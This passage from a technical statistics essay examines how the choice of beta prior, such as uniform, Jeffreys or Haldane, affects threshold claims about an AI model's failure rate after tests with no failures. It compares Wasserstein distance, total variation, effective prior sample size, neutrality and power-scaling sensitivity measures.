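No, after a clean test (one with no failures), two posteriors can be very close and still give different verdicts, or be much further apart and give the same verdict. Ghaderinezhad and colleagues write that the distance shows how close two posteriors are and, consequently, "how similar the related inferences will be". That holds for some inferences, such as a forecast of how many failures to expect, but not for claims that the failure rate is below a threshold. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are enough to show this, because the distance between their posteriors after a clean test has a simple formula.

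### The distance after n clean trials

After n trials without a failure, the uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(1, n + 1) and the Jeffreys prior gives Beta(1/2, n + 1/2). The Jeffreys posterior has more of its probability near zero, so its cumulative distribution function is the higher of the two over almost the whole range. With 200 trials, the curves cross only at a failure rate above 99.8%, and neither posterior gives such rates a probability of even 10^−500. When one curve is above the other throughout, the area between them equals the difference between the means. Apart from that negligible term, then,

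W = 1/(n + 2) − (1/2)/(n + 1) = n / (2(n + 1)(n + 2))

After 200 trials, the distance between the two means is 0.00495 − 0.00249 = 0.00246, or about 0.25 percentage points. For longer tests it is close to 1/(2n), so doubling the number of clean trials roughly halves it. But the ratio of the two means is 2(n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1.99 after 200 trials and approaches 2 as the test gets longer.

As trials without failures accumulate, the distance between the posteriors in percentage points falls because both shrink towards zero at the same speed and keep their shapes. In a long test without failures, the failure rate multiplied by the number of trials, n, has a posterior distribution that no longer depends on n. Under the uniform prior, it is an exponential distribution with mean 1. Under the Jeffreys prior, it is the distribution of half the square of a standard normal variable, which has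 mean 1/2.

The same holds for other beta priors. If two priors have first parameters a₁ > a₂, then after a long test with no failures the distance between the posteriors is about (a₁ − a₂)/n and the ratio of their means is about a₁/a₂. The priors' second parameters have little effect on either quantity.

### Three tests and their verdicts

The table applies the formula to the running example and to two other clean tests, again with a 95% standard for accepting a claim.

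| | 200 trials, "below 1%" | 2 million trials, "below one in a million" | 20 trials, "below 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between posteriors | 0.0025 | 0.00000025 | 0.022 |
| Probability of the claim, uniform prior | 86.7% | 86.5% | over 99.9999% |
| Probability of the claim, Jeffreys prior | 95.5% | 95.4% | over 99.9999% |
| Verdict | depends on the prior | depends on the prior | accepted under both |

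The distance between the posteriors is more than 80,000 times as large in the 20-trial test as in the two-million-trial test, yet the verdict depends on the prior only in the longer test. Any cut-off on the distance that flagged the longer test would therefore also flag the shorter one.

The verdict depends almost entirely on nt, the number of trials n times the threshold t. For a small t, the uniform prior gives the claim a probability of about 1 − e^(−nt). The Jeffreys prior gives it the probability that a standard normal variable falls within √(2nt) of zero. In the running example nt is 2, so the claim's probability is 86.5% under the uniform prior and 95.4% under the Jeffreys prior. With two million trials and a threshold of one in a million, nt is also 2, so the probabilities are almost the same, but the distance is smaller by a factor of 10,000.

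At the 95% standard, the Jeffreys prior leads to acceptance once nt reaches 1.92, and the uniform prior once it reaches 3.00. Between those values, the verdict depends on the prior. Accepting the claim "below 1%" takes 191 clean trials with the Jeffreys prior and 298 with the uniform prior, so the verdicts differ over a range of 107 trials. For "below one in a million", the requirements are about 1.92 million and 3.00 million trials, so the range is more than a million trials. A stricter threshold therefore widens the range of test lengths in which the verdict depends on the prior, and the distance between the posteriors within that range is smaller than at a looser threshold.

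After a test with no failures, the distance between these two posteriors depends only on the number of trials. An assessor could calculate it before deciding which claim to make, so it can't show whether a particular claim would hold under both priors.

### Why a small distance does not settle a threshold claim

The distance bounds the difference between two posteriors' means only for functions with a limited slope. The probability of a threshold claim is the mean of a step function, which jumps at the threshold. Moving a little probability a very short way across the threshold changes that mean by the full amount moved but adds almost nothing to the distance.

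*Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (Pagès and Panloup, 2026) gives an example that can be restated in terms of failure rates. Suppose one assessor is certain that the rate is 50%, and another splits belief evenly between 50% and 50.1%. The distance is 0.05 percentage points, and moving the higher value closer to 50% makes it as small as desired. But however close the two values are, the first assessor gives the claim "at most 50%" a probability of 1, and the second gives it a probability of 1/2.

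Posteriors from beta priors are smooth, which rules out this extreme case. If the density of one distribution never exceeds a constant C, the distance does limit the gap between cumulative distribution functions:

largest gap ≤ √(2 × C × W)

*Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (Gaunt and Li, 2022) cites this inequality as a standard tool. Pagès and Panloup's theorem gives the same limit in one dimension. The proof replaces the step with a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a width w. The ramp's slope is 1/w, so its mean can differ between the two posteriors by at most W/w. Replacing the step adds an error of at most Cw/2, because a range of width w holds a probability of at most Cw and the ramp's average height over that range is 1/2. A narrower ramp reduces the second term but increases the first. Their sum is smallest when w = √(2W/C),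 which gives the limit above.

In the running example, the uniform posterior has its highest density at zero, where it equals n + 1 = 201. The best ramp is 0.5 percentage points wide, about the mean of that posterior. Each of the two terms is nearly 0.5, and their sum is 0.995. Any two probabilities differ by at most 1, so this limit barely constrains the difference.

More clean trials make the bound worse, because substituting the formulas for C and W gives √(n/(n + 2)), which rises towards 1 as n grows. The distance falls in proportion to 1/n, but the peak density grows in proportion to n, so the two cancel.

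The inequality can be informative when failures are common. With 100 failures in 200 trials, the peak density is about 11 and the distance is at most 0.00017, so the probability of any threshold claim differs by at most about 6 percentage points between the two posteriors. With 10 failures in 200 trials, the limit is about 34 points.

When a test shows no failures, the bound is too loose to be useful even with a different choice of density. An assessor interested only in the 1% threshold can replace the peak density with the uniform posterior's density at 1%, which is about 27, because the density only falls beyond that point. This limits the gap at that threshold to 36 percentage points, but the actual gap is 8.8 points, and even that is enough to change the verdict. The Jeffreys posterior can't be used to set C, since its density is infinite at zero. Gaunt and Li extend the inequality to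 densities that rise to infinity as a power law, but for a peak like that of the Jeffreys posterior, the limit shrinks only with the cube root of the distance. In the running example the limit is about 2.2, more than twice the largest possible gap.

The largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions stays at about 30 percentage points however many trials pass without a failure, so the loose inequality is not the only problem. With 200 trials, the largest gap occurs near a threshold of 0.16%. The probability that the failure rate is below that threshold is about 27% under the uniform prior and about 58% under the Jeffreys prior. With two million trials, a gap of nearly the same size occurs at a threshold 10,000 times lower.

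Pagès and Panloup point out that the two kinds of closeness agree when distributions approach a limit with a continuous cumulative distribution function. This condition fails for posteriors after tests with no failures, because they approach certainty that the failure rate is zero, a limit whose cumulative distribution function jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Assessors usually run longer tests to support lower thresholds, so the thresholds move towards the jump as data accumulate.

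Conversely, if two priors lead to nearly the same posterior probability for every threshold claim, the distance between their posteriors must also be small. That distance is the area between the curves, which can't exceed the largest vertical gap because failure rates range from 0 to 1.

### Reading the distance as expected failures

After a clean test, the distance equals the difference between the two posterior means, so an assessor can multiply it by the number of future uses to get the difference between the two forecasts of failures. In a million uses with inputs like those in the test, an assessor with the uniform prior should expect about 4,950 failures after 200 clean trials, and one with the Jeffreys prior about 2,490. The difference is 2,463, which is a million times the distance of 0.002463.

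By this standard, the distance ranks the three tests correctly. After 20 clean trials, the forecasts for a million uses are about 45,500 and 23,800 failures, so the prior matters a great deal even though both assessors are sure that the rate is below 50%. After two million clean trials, the forecasts are 0.5 and 0.25. In general, the difference is roughly the number of uses divided by twice the number of trials. Even a difference of a quarter of a failure can matter if people then use the system a billion times, because the forecasts become 500 and 250.

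When a decision depends on the posterior mean, a small enough distance between two posteriors also guarantees that they lead to the same choice. Suppose a developer will replace an older model, which fails 0.8% of the time, if the new model's expected failure rate is lower. After 200 clean trials, that expected rate is 0.495% under the uniform prior, which is 0.305 percentage points below the older model's rate. Any posterior less than 0.305 points from this one must lead to the same choice, including the Jeffreys posterior, which is 0.246 points away. If the older model failed 0.4% of the time, the margin would be only 0.095 points, and the distance would no longer guarantee the same choice. The developer would then keep the older model under the uniform prior but replace it under the Jeffreys prior.

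This also lets the assessor judge the distance, which otherwise has no standard, against the margin of the decision. The comparison doesn't show which forecast to believe. The uniform prior gives the higher forecast, and choosing it out of caution about the new model could mean keeping a worse model. Winkler and colleagues warn that noninformative priors chosen to be conservative can backfire in later decisions, and conclude that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

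### The same posteriors on a logarithmic scale

People who assess rare failures often think in ratios, and measuring the distance on the natural logarithm of the failure rate gives equal ratios equal weight.

The calculation again reduces to a difference in means, now between the means of log p. For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the mean of log p is ψ(a) − ψ(a + b), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. After k failures in n trials, with k much smaller than n, the distance between the uniform and Jeffreys posteriors is

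ψ(k + 1) − ψ(k + 1/2) − 1/(n + 1)

The number of trials appears only in the last term, which soon becomes negligible as trials accumulate. When k is zero, the first two terms together equal 2 ln 2, or 1.386, so the distance approaches that value. Each failure reduces the distance, the first by 1, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/15.

| Failures in 200 trials | Distance in percentage points | Ratio of posterior means | Log-scale distance | Log-scale distance in a very long test |
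|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 1.99 | 1.381 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 1.33 | 0.381 | 0.386 |
| 3 | 0.239 | 1.14 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 1.04 | 0.044 | 0.049 |

In percentage points, the distance is only a tenth smaller after 10 failures than after none. On the logarithmic scale it is more than 95% smaller, in line with the ratio of the forecasts, which falls from about 2 to 1.04. On this scale, the effect of the prior shrinks with the number of failures, not the number of trials.

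A log-scale distance of 1.386 corresponds to a factor of 4, since e^1.386 = 4. When the two posteriors are compared percentile by percentile, the failure rate under the uniform prior is four times the rate under the Jeffreys prior, as a geometric mean. The factor is about 1.5 at the 95th percentile, which gives the upper credible bounds, 3 at the median and 26 at the 5th percentile. Much of the average therefore comes from very low rates, where a test with no failures provides almost no information and the priors differ most.

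This sensitivity to very low rates can also mislead. Xue, Zito and Miller (2024), in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, use a similar scale, the log-odds, because it shows differences in magnitude near zero. They warn that the prior can strongly influence the posterior when the true rate is about 1/n or lower. In one of their examples, an assessor expects a rate near 0.1% and so chooses a beta prior with that mean and the weight of 10 earlier trials, Beta(0.01, 9.99). This seemingly natural prior puts 96% of its probability on rates below 0.1%, much of it on rates far too low to matter.

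Xue and colleagues then calculated how often a 95% credible interval from 100 trials would contain the true rate. When the true rate was exactly 0.1%, the interval contained it only about 10% of the time, because about 90% of 100-trial tests at that rate have no failures, and after each of these the interval lies entirely below 0.1%. For a given prior weight, they recommend the beta prior with the highest density at the expected rate. The resulting intervals contained the true rate much more reliably.

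After 100 trials without a failure, the distance between the posteriors from Beta(0.01, 9.99) and the uniform prior is just under one percentage point. On the natural-log scale it is about 100, a factor of roughly 10^43. Neither distance helps an assessor decide whether to accept a claim about a rate of 1%. The first is small even though the posteriors disagree about rates that may matter, and the second comes mostly from disagreement about rates so low that no one would ever see a failure.

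### How many failures are enough

Fudenberg and colleagues' theorem about rare events also depends on failures, through their expected number np, where p is the true rate. For any tolerance ε, there is a constant N such that, whenever np is at least N, the posterior mean is within a fraction ε of p with probability at least 1 − ε. N depends on the prior and ε but not on p, so the theorem applies however rare the event is.

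The tolerance is relative. An estimate of 0.2% for a true rate of 0.1% is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but its relative error is 100%. An earlier theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman also leads to a condition for small relative errors, but it requires the expected number of failures to exceed a threshold that grows in proportion to 1/p. An event ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as many trials under that condition, compared with ten times as many under the newer one.

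The theorem applies to priors whose density is positive and continuous between 0 and 1 and behaves like a power of p near 0 and like a power of 1 − p near 1. This includes the Jeffreys prior, even though its density goes to infinity at both ends. The density may also fall to zero at p = 0, but the faster it falls, the more failures the data must contain. For the prior Beta(j, 1), N must exceed j/3.

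For the uniform prior, Fudenberg and colleagues show that N can be 2/ε³. A tolerance of 20% then requires 250 expected failures, or 2.5 million trials if the true rate is 0.01%. This requirement is higher than necessary because it comes from a simple inequality, but most tests for rare dangerous behaviour would fall far short of even a much lower one.

Fudenberg and colleagues give the mean squared error under the uniform prior as [np(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)²]/(n + 2)². When p is 1/n, so that one failure is expected, its square root is about 1.4/n, or 1.4 times the true rate. If p stays at 1/n as n grows, the error in percentage points shrinks, as does the distance between the posteriors, but the error relative to the true rate does not.

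A test with no failures almost never meets the theorem's condition. If the expected number of failures, np, were even 5, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%, and if it were 250, the chance would be about e^(−250). Seeing no failures is therefore evidence that np is small, in which case the theorem gives no assurance about the posterior mean. A longer test helps only once it begins to produce failures.

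The condition can't be weakened, because a beta prior sets a minimum posterior mean for a given number of trials. With the uniform prior and 200 trials, the posterior mean is at least 0.495%, even with no failures. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate is therefore at least 4.95 times the true rate. The Jeffreys prior lowers the minimum to 0.249%, which is still about 2.5 times the true rate. Fudenberg and colleagues make the same argument in general, choosing a true rate so far below the minimum that the relative error must exceed 100%.

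The result also extends to comparisons between two rare events. In one example, a physician chooses a new drug over surgery only if the drug's estimated risk of a serious complication is lower by a set margin. If surgery is safer, the physician chooses it with high probability once there are enough patients, unless the drug's complication rate is below N/n. An assessor who ranks two AI models by their estimated failure rates would face the same limit.

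The result can fail for priors that vanish exponentially fast at zero, such as a density proportional to e^(−1/p), which gives low failure rates almost no prior probability. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that under this prior the posterior mean is at least 1/(8√n) whatever the data. For 200 trials that bound is 0.88%, and after 200 trials without a failure the posterior mean is about 7%. The number of trials needed for a given relative accuracy grows with 1/p².

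After 200 clean trials, the forecast under this prior is about 14 times as high as under the uniform prior, and the Wasserstein distance between the two posteriors is nearly 7 percentage points. After two million, the forecast is about 1,400 times as high, but the distance is only about 0.07 percentage points. With more clean trials, the distance shrinks even though the ratio between the forecasts grows.

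Few assessors would defend this prior, since it gives failure rates below 1% a probability of less than 10^−46. They are more likely to meet a milder version of the problem when they use a normal distribution for the log-odds, a common choice in statistical models that combine several groups of data. The resulting density for p also vanishes at zero faster than any power of p. It falls much more slowly than e^(−1/p), but the theorem still doesn't cover it.

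### The Haldane prior after a clean test

Ghaderinezhad and Ley bound the distance between the posteriors from the Haldane prior, Beta(0,0), and any Beta(α, β) prior. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n. When no trial, or every trial, produces the event, the Haldane prior gives no proper posterior, as they acknowledge. There is then no distance to measure, although they say the 1/n rate holds in these cases too.

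For the uniform prior and 200 clean trials, the formulas still give a lower bound of 1/202 and an upper bound of 1/200, or 0.495 and 0.5 percentage points. These bounds have a meaning if the assessor replaces Beta(0,0) with Beta(δ, δ) and lets δ approach zero. The resulting posteriors are proper and concentrate at a failure rate of zero. Their distance from the posterior from the uniform prior approaches that posterior's mean, 1/(n + 2), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The remark is therefore true in this limit, but there the assessor would be certain after a single clean trial that the system never fails.

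Software can hide the problem. R's standard function for sampling from a beta distribution returns zero for every draw from Beta(0, 200) and gives no error, so a program that estimates the distance from samples will report a plausible value.

Two posteriors can be close in percentage points and still support very different conclusions about very low failure rates. Beta(0.001, 0.001) is a proper prior very close to Haldane's. After 200 trials without a failure, its posterior is 0.49 percentage points from the uniform prior's posterior, only twice the distance between the Jeffreys and uniform posteriors. Yet the posterior probability that the failure rate is below one in a million is 99.2% under this prior and 0.02% under the uniform prior. On the logarithmic scale, the distance between these two posteriors is about 1,000, and it grows without limit as the prior approaches Haldane's.

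## Do other measures of prior influence work better for rare failures?

Several other measures fix a particular weakness of the Wasserstein distance. After a clean test, though, none reliably shows whether a threshold claim depends on the prior, because statisticians designed them for other questions, such as how much the data narrowed a disagreement or how many observations a prior is equivalent to. The running example is a useful check on each measure because we already know that the claim "below 1%" passes under the Jeffreys prior (95.5%) but not under the uniform prior (86.7%).

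### Scaling by the distance between the priors

The WIM has no standard for what counts as large. Mingo and colleagues try to supply one by dividing the distance between the posteriors by the distance between the priors:

scaled WIM = (distance between posteriors) / (distance between priors)

A ratio below 1 means the data brought the two assessors closer together, and a ratio above 1 means they moved further apart. The ratio has no units, so it is the same whether the failure rate is given in percent or in failures per thousand. Mingo and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance.

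They tried the measure on the Hudson Bay Company's records of hare and lynx pelts, using a standard model of predators and prey. They compared a published set of priors with three alternatives and found ratios of 0.941, 1.482 and 1.619. They conclude that the difference in posterior means is close to zero when the ratio is below 1, but in their own results the alternative with a ratio of 0.941 raised the estimated initial number of hares from 16.4 to 48.7. The ratio for that parameter alone was 2.457, but the ratio for the initial number of lynxes was only 0.415, so the combined ratio hid the large effect on hares.

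Mingo and colleagues also take a ratio below 1 as a sign that the prior under study has less impact than the baseline prior. That can't be right, because swapping the two priors leaves the ratio unchanged. They acknowledge that users can currently interpret only whether the ratio is above or below 1.

For a failure rate, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the uniform and Jeffreys priors is 1/π − 1/4, or about 0.068. After 200 clean trials, the distance between the posteriors is about 0.0025, so the ratio of posterior distance to prior distance is 0.036. With the Wasserstein-2 distance, the ratio is about 0.039. The verdict still depends on the prior, although either ratio makes it look as if the test removed 96% of the disagreement. The ratio is small because both priors spread their probability over all rates from 0 to 1, and even a short clean test pushes both posteriors close to zero.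 The distance between the priors doesn't depend on the length of the test, so the scaled WIM ranks clean tests of different lengths exactly as the WIM does.

A ratio above 1 can be just as misleading. Suppose one assessor holds the uniform prior, and another assigns a probability of 0.1% to the model never failing and spreads the rest uniformly. Their priors are 0.05 percentage points apart. After 200 clean trials, that 0.1% has grown to about 17%, and the posteriors are 0.083 points apart. The ratio is about 1.7, so the data increased the disagreement. But both assessors decline to accept the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, to which they assign probabilities of 86.7% and 89.0%.

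### Total variation and Hellinger distance

Total variation, the largest gap between two distributions' probabilities for any one event, has a close relative in the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two densities, f₁ and f₂, overlap:

H = √(1 − ∫ √(f₁(p) × f₂(p)) dp)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Neither distance depends on how far apart two failure rates are, so both stay the same when an assessor replaces the failure rate with its logarithm or its log-odds.

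Longer clean tests shrink the posteriors but keep their shapes, and these two distances ignore scale. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, shows that the shape also settles for any other fixed number of failures k. As the number of trials n grows, the posterior from a Beta(a, a) prior approaches a gamma distribution with shape a + k and a scale of 1/n. For the uniform and Jeffreys priors after a clean test, the limits are

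total variation = erf(1/√π) + e^(−1/π) − 1 ≈ 0.302

Hellinger = √(1 − Γ(3/4)/π^(1/4)) ≈ 0.282

where erf is the error function and Γ the gamma function. With only 20 clean trials the distances are already 0.29 and 0.27. Further clean trials barely change them, but failures do. In a long test with one failure, total variation is 0.17 and the Hellinger distance 0.15, and with ten failures both are about 0.06. In this they resemble the Wasserstein distance on a logarithmic scale.

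The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities, also settles at a constant after a clean test. The constant is 0.28 when averaging over the uniform prior's posterior and 0.41 when averaging over the Jeffreys prior's posterior.

Total variation is also more useful for threshold claims. "The failure rate is below 1%" is an event, so its probability can't differ between the two posteriors by more than the total variation distance, which is 30 percentage points here. The Hellinger distance gives a looser limit, H√(2 − H²), which is about 39 points. The actual difference is 8.8 points.

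A limit of 30 points can sometimes show that neither assessor will accept a claim at a 95% standard. The claim "below 0.5%" has a probability of 63% under the uniform prior, so it can have at most 94% under the Jeffreys prior. But the limit can never show that both assessors will accept a claim, because even a claim that was certain under the uniform prior would be guaranteed only 70% under the Jeffreys prior. To confirm that both will accept a claim, the total variation distance must be below 0.05, which for these two priors takes about 16 failures.

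### How many trials is a prior worth?

An effective prior sample size expresses the information in a prior as a number of observations. For a Beta(a, b) prior, the simplest version is a + b, the number of imaginary earlier trials. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) instead measures size relative to the uniform prior, which gives a nominal size of a + b − 2. The uniform prior then has a size of 0 and the Jeffreys prior a size of −1.

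The Jeffreys prior contains half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary success, while the uniform prior contains one of each. This difference of one imaginary trial, against 200 real ones, changes the probability of the claim "below 1%" by 8.8 percentage points. Almost all of that change comes from removing the half failure, because the data contain no failures. Removing only the half success from the uniform prior lowers the probability by less than 0.1 percentage points.

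The nominal size can't reflect this because it adds failures and successes together. A Beta(1/2, 3/2) prior has the same nominal size as the uniform prior, yet after 200 clean trials it gives the claim a probability of 95.6%, which is enough to accept the claim.

Jones and colleagues make the related objection that nominal sizes ignore the observed data and so can't show when the data conflict with the prior. Some earlier measures have the same fault because they compare the prior only with a hypothetical posterior. Others average over datasets resampled from the original one. This requires a large sample, and if the original test had no failures, the resampled datasets won't have any either.

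Their own measure asks how many extra observations an analyst with a baseline prior would need to reach the same posterior as an analyst with the prior of interest. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the posterior from each prior using the observed data.
2. Draw a failure rate from the posterior under the prior of interest, and simulate extra trials at that rate. Do this separately for every number of extra trials up to a chosen maximum, and produce two independent sets.
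3. Add one set to the baseline analysis, and find the number of extra trials that brings its posterior closest to the original posterior from the prior of interest, by the Wasserstein-2 distance.
4. Add the other set to the analysis with the prior of interest, and find the number that brings its posterior closest to the original baseline posterior.
5. Take the number from whichever of these comparisons achieved the smaller distance. It is positive if the extra trials went to the baseline analysis, and negative if they went to the other.
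6. Repeat the simulation many times and average the results.

A positive result means the prior of interest had more influence than the baseline, and a negative result means it had less. The WIM doesn't show which of the two had more influence.

Jones and colleagues tested the measure with a Beta(5, 5) prior, whose nominal size is 8, on samples of 20 births from a dataset on the sex of newborns. The measure averaged about 7.5 when half of the births in a sample were girls, matching the prior's mean, and about 12 when only a tenth were. They also found wide variation between simulations of the same dataset, which they regard as genuine uncertainty about how many extra observations would be needed.

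That uncertainty becomes extreme after a test with no failures. Suppose the uniform prior is the baseline and the Jeffreys prior is the prior of interest. After 200 clean trials, an analyst with the uniform prior needs about 130 more clean trials to come closest to the Jeffreys posterior from the original 200. Matching that posterior's mean exactly would take 200 more, doubling the test. The nominal size of −1 includes half a failure, which can therefore be worth more than a hundred clean trials.

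But the simulated trials may also contain a failure. If a single failure appears among about 75 trials added to the Jeffreys analysis, the posterior comes slightly closer to the uniform one, and the result is about −75. The Jeffreys prior can therefore appear much more influential than the uniform prior in one simulation and much less influential in the next, and the average of the two results could be near zero. Jones and colleagues suggest reporting several quantiles along with the average, which would at least show that the results are split.

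Ghaderinezhad and colleagues had similar trouble with this measure when they compared it with the WIM on simulated binomial data. Even after they averaged over 1,000 datasets, its relationship with the WIM was erratic for the Jeffreys and Beta(1/3,1/3) priors in the longer tests, and it did not decrease with the number of trials. They saw this as an advantage of the WIM. For rare failures, the lack of a decrease is less of a defect than it seems, because the number of clean trials needed to make up for a different prior does grow with the length of the test.

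### Neutrality

Kerman compared the posterior with the observed rate, using a measure called neutrality, which is the posterior probability that the true rate lies below the observed rate. The ideal value is 1/2, because under a neutral prior the true rate should be about equally likely to fall above or below the observed rate. Unlike the other measures so far, neutrality needs only one prior.

With one event in 40 trials, the probability that the true rate is above the observed 2.5% is 73% under the uniform prior, 57% under the Jeffreys prior and 37% under the Haldane prior. If there is still only one event, more trials move the probability under the uniform prior further from 50%, from 59% with three trials towards 74% as the number of trials grows without limit. Kerman proposed Beta(1/3,1/3) as a default because it keeps the probability between 49% and 51% for any number of trials, as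 long as the observed rate is neither 0 nor 1.

Neutrality can't distinguish between priors when a test finds no failures. The observed rate is then zero, and no failure rate lies below it, so Neutrality is zero under every beta prior with a proper posterior. It is the same for the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior and a prior under which the model is almost certainly safe.

Kerman's "neutral" prior, Beta(1/3,1/3), is not neutral in this case either. After 200 clean trials, it gives the claim "below 1%" a probability of 97.5%, higher than under the Jeffreys prior. An evaluator using it would accept the claim after fewer than 150 clean trials, compared with 191 under the Jeffreys prior and 298 under the uniform prior. Kerman acknowledges that the effect of a default prior is most conspicuous when no events occur, because the posterior quantiles, relative to the number of trials, then depend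 only on the prior. He considers "noninformative" a conventional label and argues that choosing a prior always means choosing how much information to put in.

Kerman was motivated by a problem close to that of threshold claims. Early clinical trials often classify a drug as promising if the posterior probability that its success rate exceeds a fixed threshold is high enough. He warns that if a supposedly noninformative prior shifts probability to one side of the observed rate, it will tend to shift these posterior probabilities too.

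### Small changes to a single prior

An assessor with only one prior can use local sensitivity methods to check whether the result is fragile. These methods change the prior slightly and measure how much the result changes. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) do this by raising the prior density to a power α close to 1. This strengthens the prior relative to the data when α is above 1 and weakens it when α is below 1.

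Their method reweights random draws from the original posterior, so it doesn't require a new analysis for each power α. Each draw's weight is the prior density at that point raised to the power α − 1. The analyst can then compare any quantity of interest before and after changing the prior, or compute a distance between the two posteriors. Kallioinen and colleagues use a distance based on cumulative distribution functions that always lies between 0 and 1. They also define a local sensitivity, the rate at which a result changes per doubling of α, measured at α = 1.

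For a beta prior, power-scaling has a simple form:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1)

If a and b are both 1, the new parameters are also 1 for every α. The uniform prior therefore never changes, and an assessor who starts from it will find no prior sensitivity, whatever the data or the claim. Kallioinen and colleagues state that the method works only for non-uniform priors.

Starting from the Jeffreys prior gives a very different impression. Power-scaling turns it into Beta(1 − α/2, 1 − α/2), which runs from the uniform prior at α = 0 to the Haldane prior at α = 2. The table shows how support for a failure rate below 1% changes with α after 200 trials without a failure.

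| Power α | Scaled prior | Probability of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Beta(0.75, 0.75) | 91.6% | not accepted |
| 0.9 | Beta(0.55, 0.55) | 94.8% | not accepted |
| 1 | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 95.5% | accepted |
| 1.1 | Beta(0.45, 0.45) | 96.2% | accepted |
| 2 | Beta(0, 0) | no proper posterior | none |

Weakening the prior by only a tenth changes the verdict. The local sensitivity is about 4.6 percentage points per doubling, which is large compared with the claim's half-point passing margin. An assessor who chose the Jeffreys prior would therefore see the problem by power-scaling, but one who chose the uniform prior would not, although both ran the same test.

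The reweighting also becomes unreliable when the change to the prior is large. At powers of 1.5 and above, the weights for the Jeffreys prior have infinite variance, because a few draws very close to zero dominate the result. Kallioinen and colleagues use a version of the calculation that includes a warning for this problem. With beta priors, an assessor can avoid it by computing the scaled posterior directly.

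The same technique can scale the likelihood. After a clean test, raising the likelihood to the power 0.8 has exactly the same effect as running 160 trials instead of 200. The assessor with the uniform prior would at least see the claim's probability fall from 86.7% to about 80%, which shows that the result depends heavily on the amount of data.

Power-scaling a prior slightly tests only one direction of change. It can't move the prior's centre without also altering its shape, and it can't add probability at a rate of exactly zero, although reserving just 1% for that possibility would change the conclusion drawn from the uniform prior. Kallioinen and colleagues say that finding no sensitivity means only that the method detected none of this type. They also warn analysts not to keep adjusting a prior until the warnings disappear, since the method is meant to find priors chosen without enough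 thought.

### The change in the claim's probability

An assessor who cares about a threshold claim can skip these measures and calculate the claim's posterior probability under each prior. The next table shows the difference between these probabilities alongside the other measures for the three clean tests from the previous section. All values compare the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

| Measure | 200 trials, "below 1%" | 2 million trials, "below one in a million" | 20 trials, "below 50%" |
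|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled WIM (Wasserstein-1) | 0.036 | 0.0000037 | 0.32 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Nominal size of the Jeffreys prior | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neutrality, either prior | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the claim's probability | 8.8 points | 9.0 points | under 0.0001 points |
| Does the verdict depend on the prior? | yes | yes | no |

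Only the change in the claim's probability separates the 20-trial test, where both assessors accept the claim, from the other two. The scaled WIM is highest for the 20-trial test, even though it is the only one where the prior doesn't affect the verdict. The other measures are almost the same for all three tests because they depend on the priors and the data but not on the claim.

The obvious objection to the direct measure is that it depends on the threshold. After 200 clean trials, the probabilities under the two priors differ by about 30 percentage points for the claim "below 0.16%" but by 1.3 points for "below 2%". A developer could choose the threshold after seeing the data to make a result look robust. They could choose the standard in the same way, since both assessors would accept "below 1%" at an 85% standard and neither would at 97%.

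This is a good reason to fix the threshold and the standard before the test, but not to prefer a measure that ignores them. Whether a verdict depends on the prior varies with the claim, so any measure that gives the same result for every claim must be wrong about some of them. Assessors can also report the result without committing to one threshold. A prior leads to acceptance exactly when the threshold is at or above its upper credible bound. The 95% bounds are 0.95% under the Jeffreys prior and 1.48% under the uniform prior, so the choice between them changes the verdict for thresholds from 0.95% up to 1.48% and no others.

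On a graph of the two cumulative distribution functions, the WIM is the whole area between the curves, while the change in the claim's probability is only the vertical gap at the threshold. For these priors, the total variation distance is the largest such gap.

The direct comparison still covers only the priors that someone thought to include. An assessor who compared the Jeffreys prior with Kerman's Beta(1/3,1/3) would find probabilities of 95.5% and 97.5% and accept the claim under both, without learning that they would reject it under the uniform prior.

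## What can be concluded when the prior is only partly known?

An assessor who can state only part of a prior can still calculate the lowest probability of a claim under any prior consistent with that part. If this lowest value meets the 95% standard, the claim meets it whatever the rest of the prior is. Comparing a finite list of priors can't guarantee this, because infinitely many other priors remain untested.

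### From a list of priors to a class

Robust Bayesian analysis uses a class of priors and finds the smallest and largest posterior probabilities of a claim across that class. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the gap between these two values shows how robust the conclusion is. The gap concerns the claim itself, unlike a distance between two named posteriors.

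The class of priors has to exclude some, because a prior concentrated enough on one failure rate can largely determine the conclusion. A prior that puts all its probability on a 2% failure rate gives the claim "below 1%" a probability of 0% whatever the test finds, and one that puts it all on 0.1% gives the claim 100%. Excluding only these priors still leaves a range of 0% to 100%, because a prior can give every rate some probability and put nearly all of it near 2% or 0.1%.

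One common class of priors starts from a single prior and lets a small share of it be anything. Suppose an assessor keeps 99% of the uniform prior and leaves the other 1% open. After 200 clean trials, placing that 1% at a rate of zero raises the probability that the failure rate is below 1% to 95.6%, as in the earlier example based on Haldane's idea, but placing it just above 1% lowers the probability to 68%. With the Jeffreys prior, the range is 92% to 96%. Both ranges include 95%, so reassigning 1% of either prior can change whether the probability reaches 95%.

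### The least favourable prior for a threshold claim

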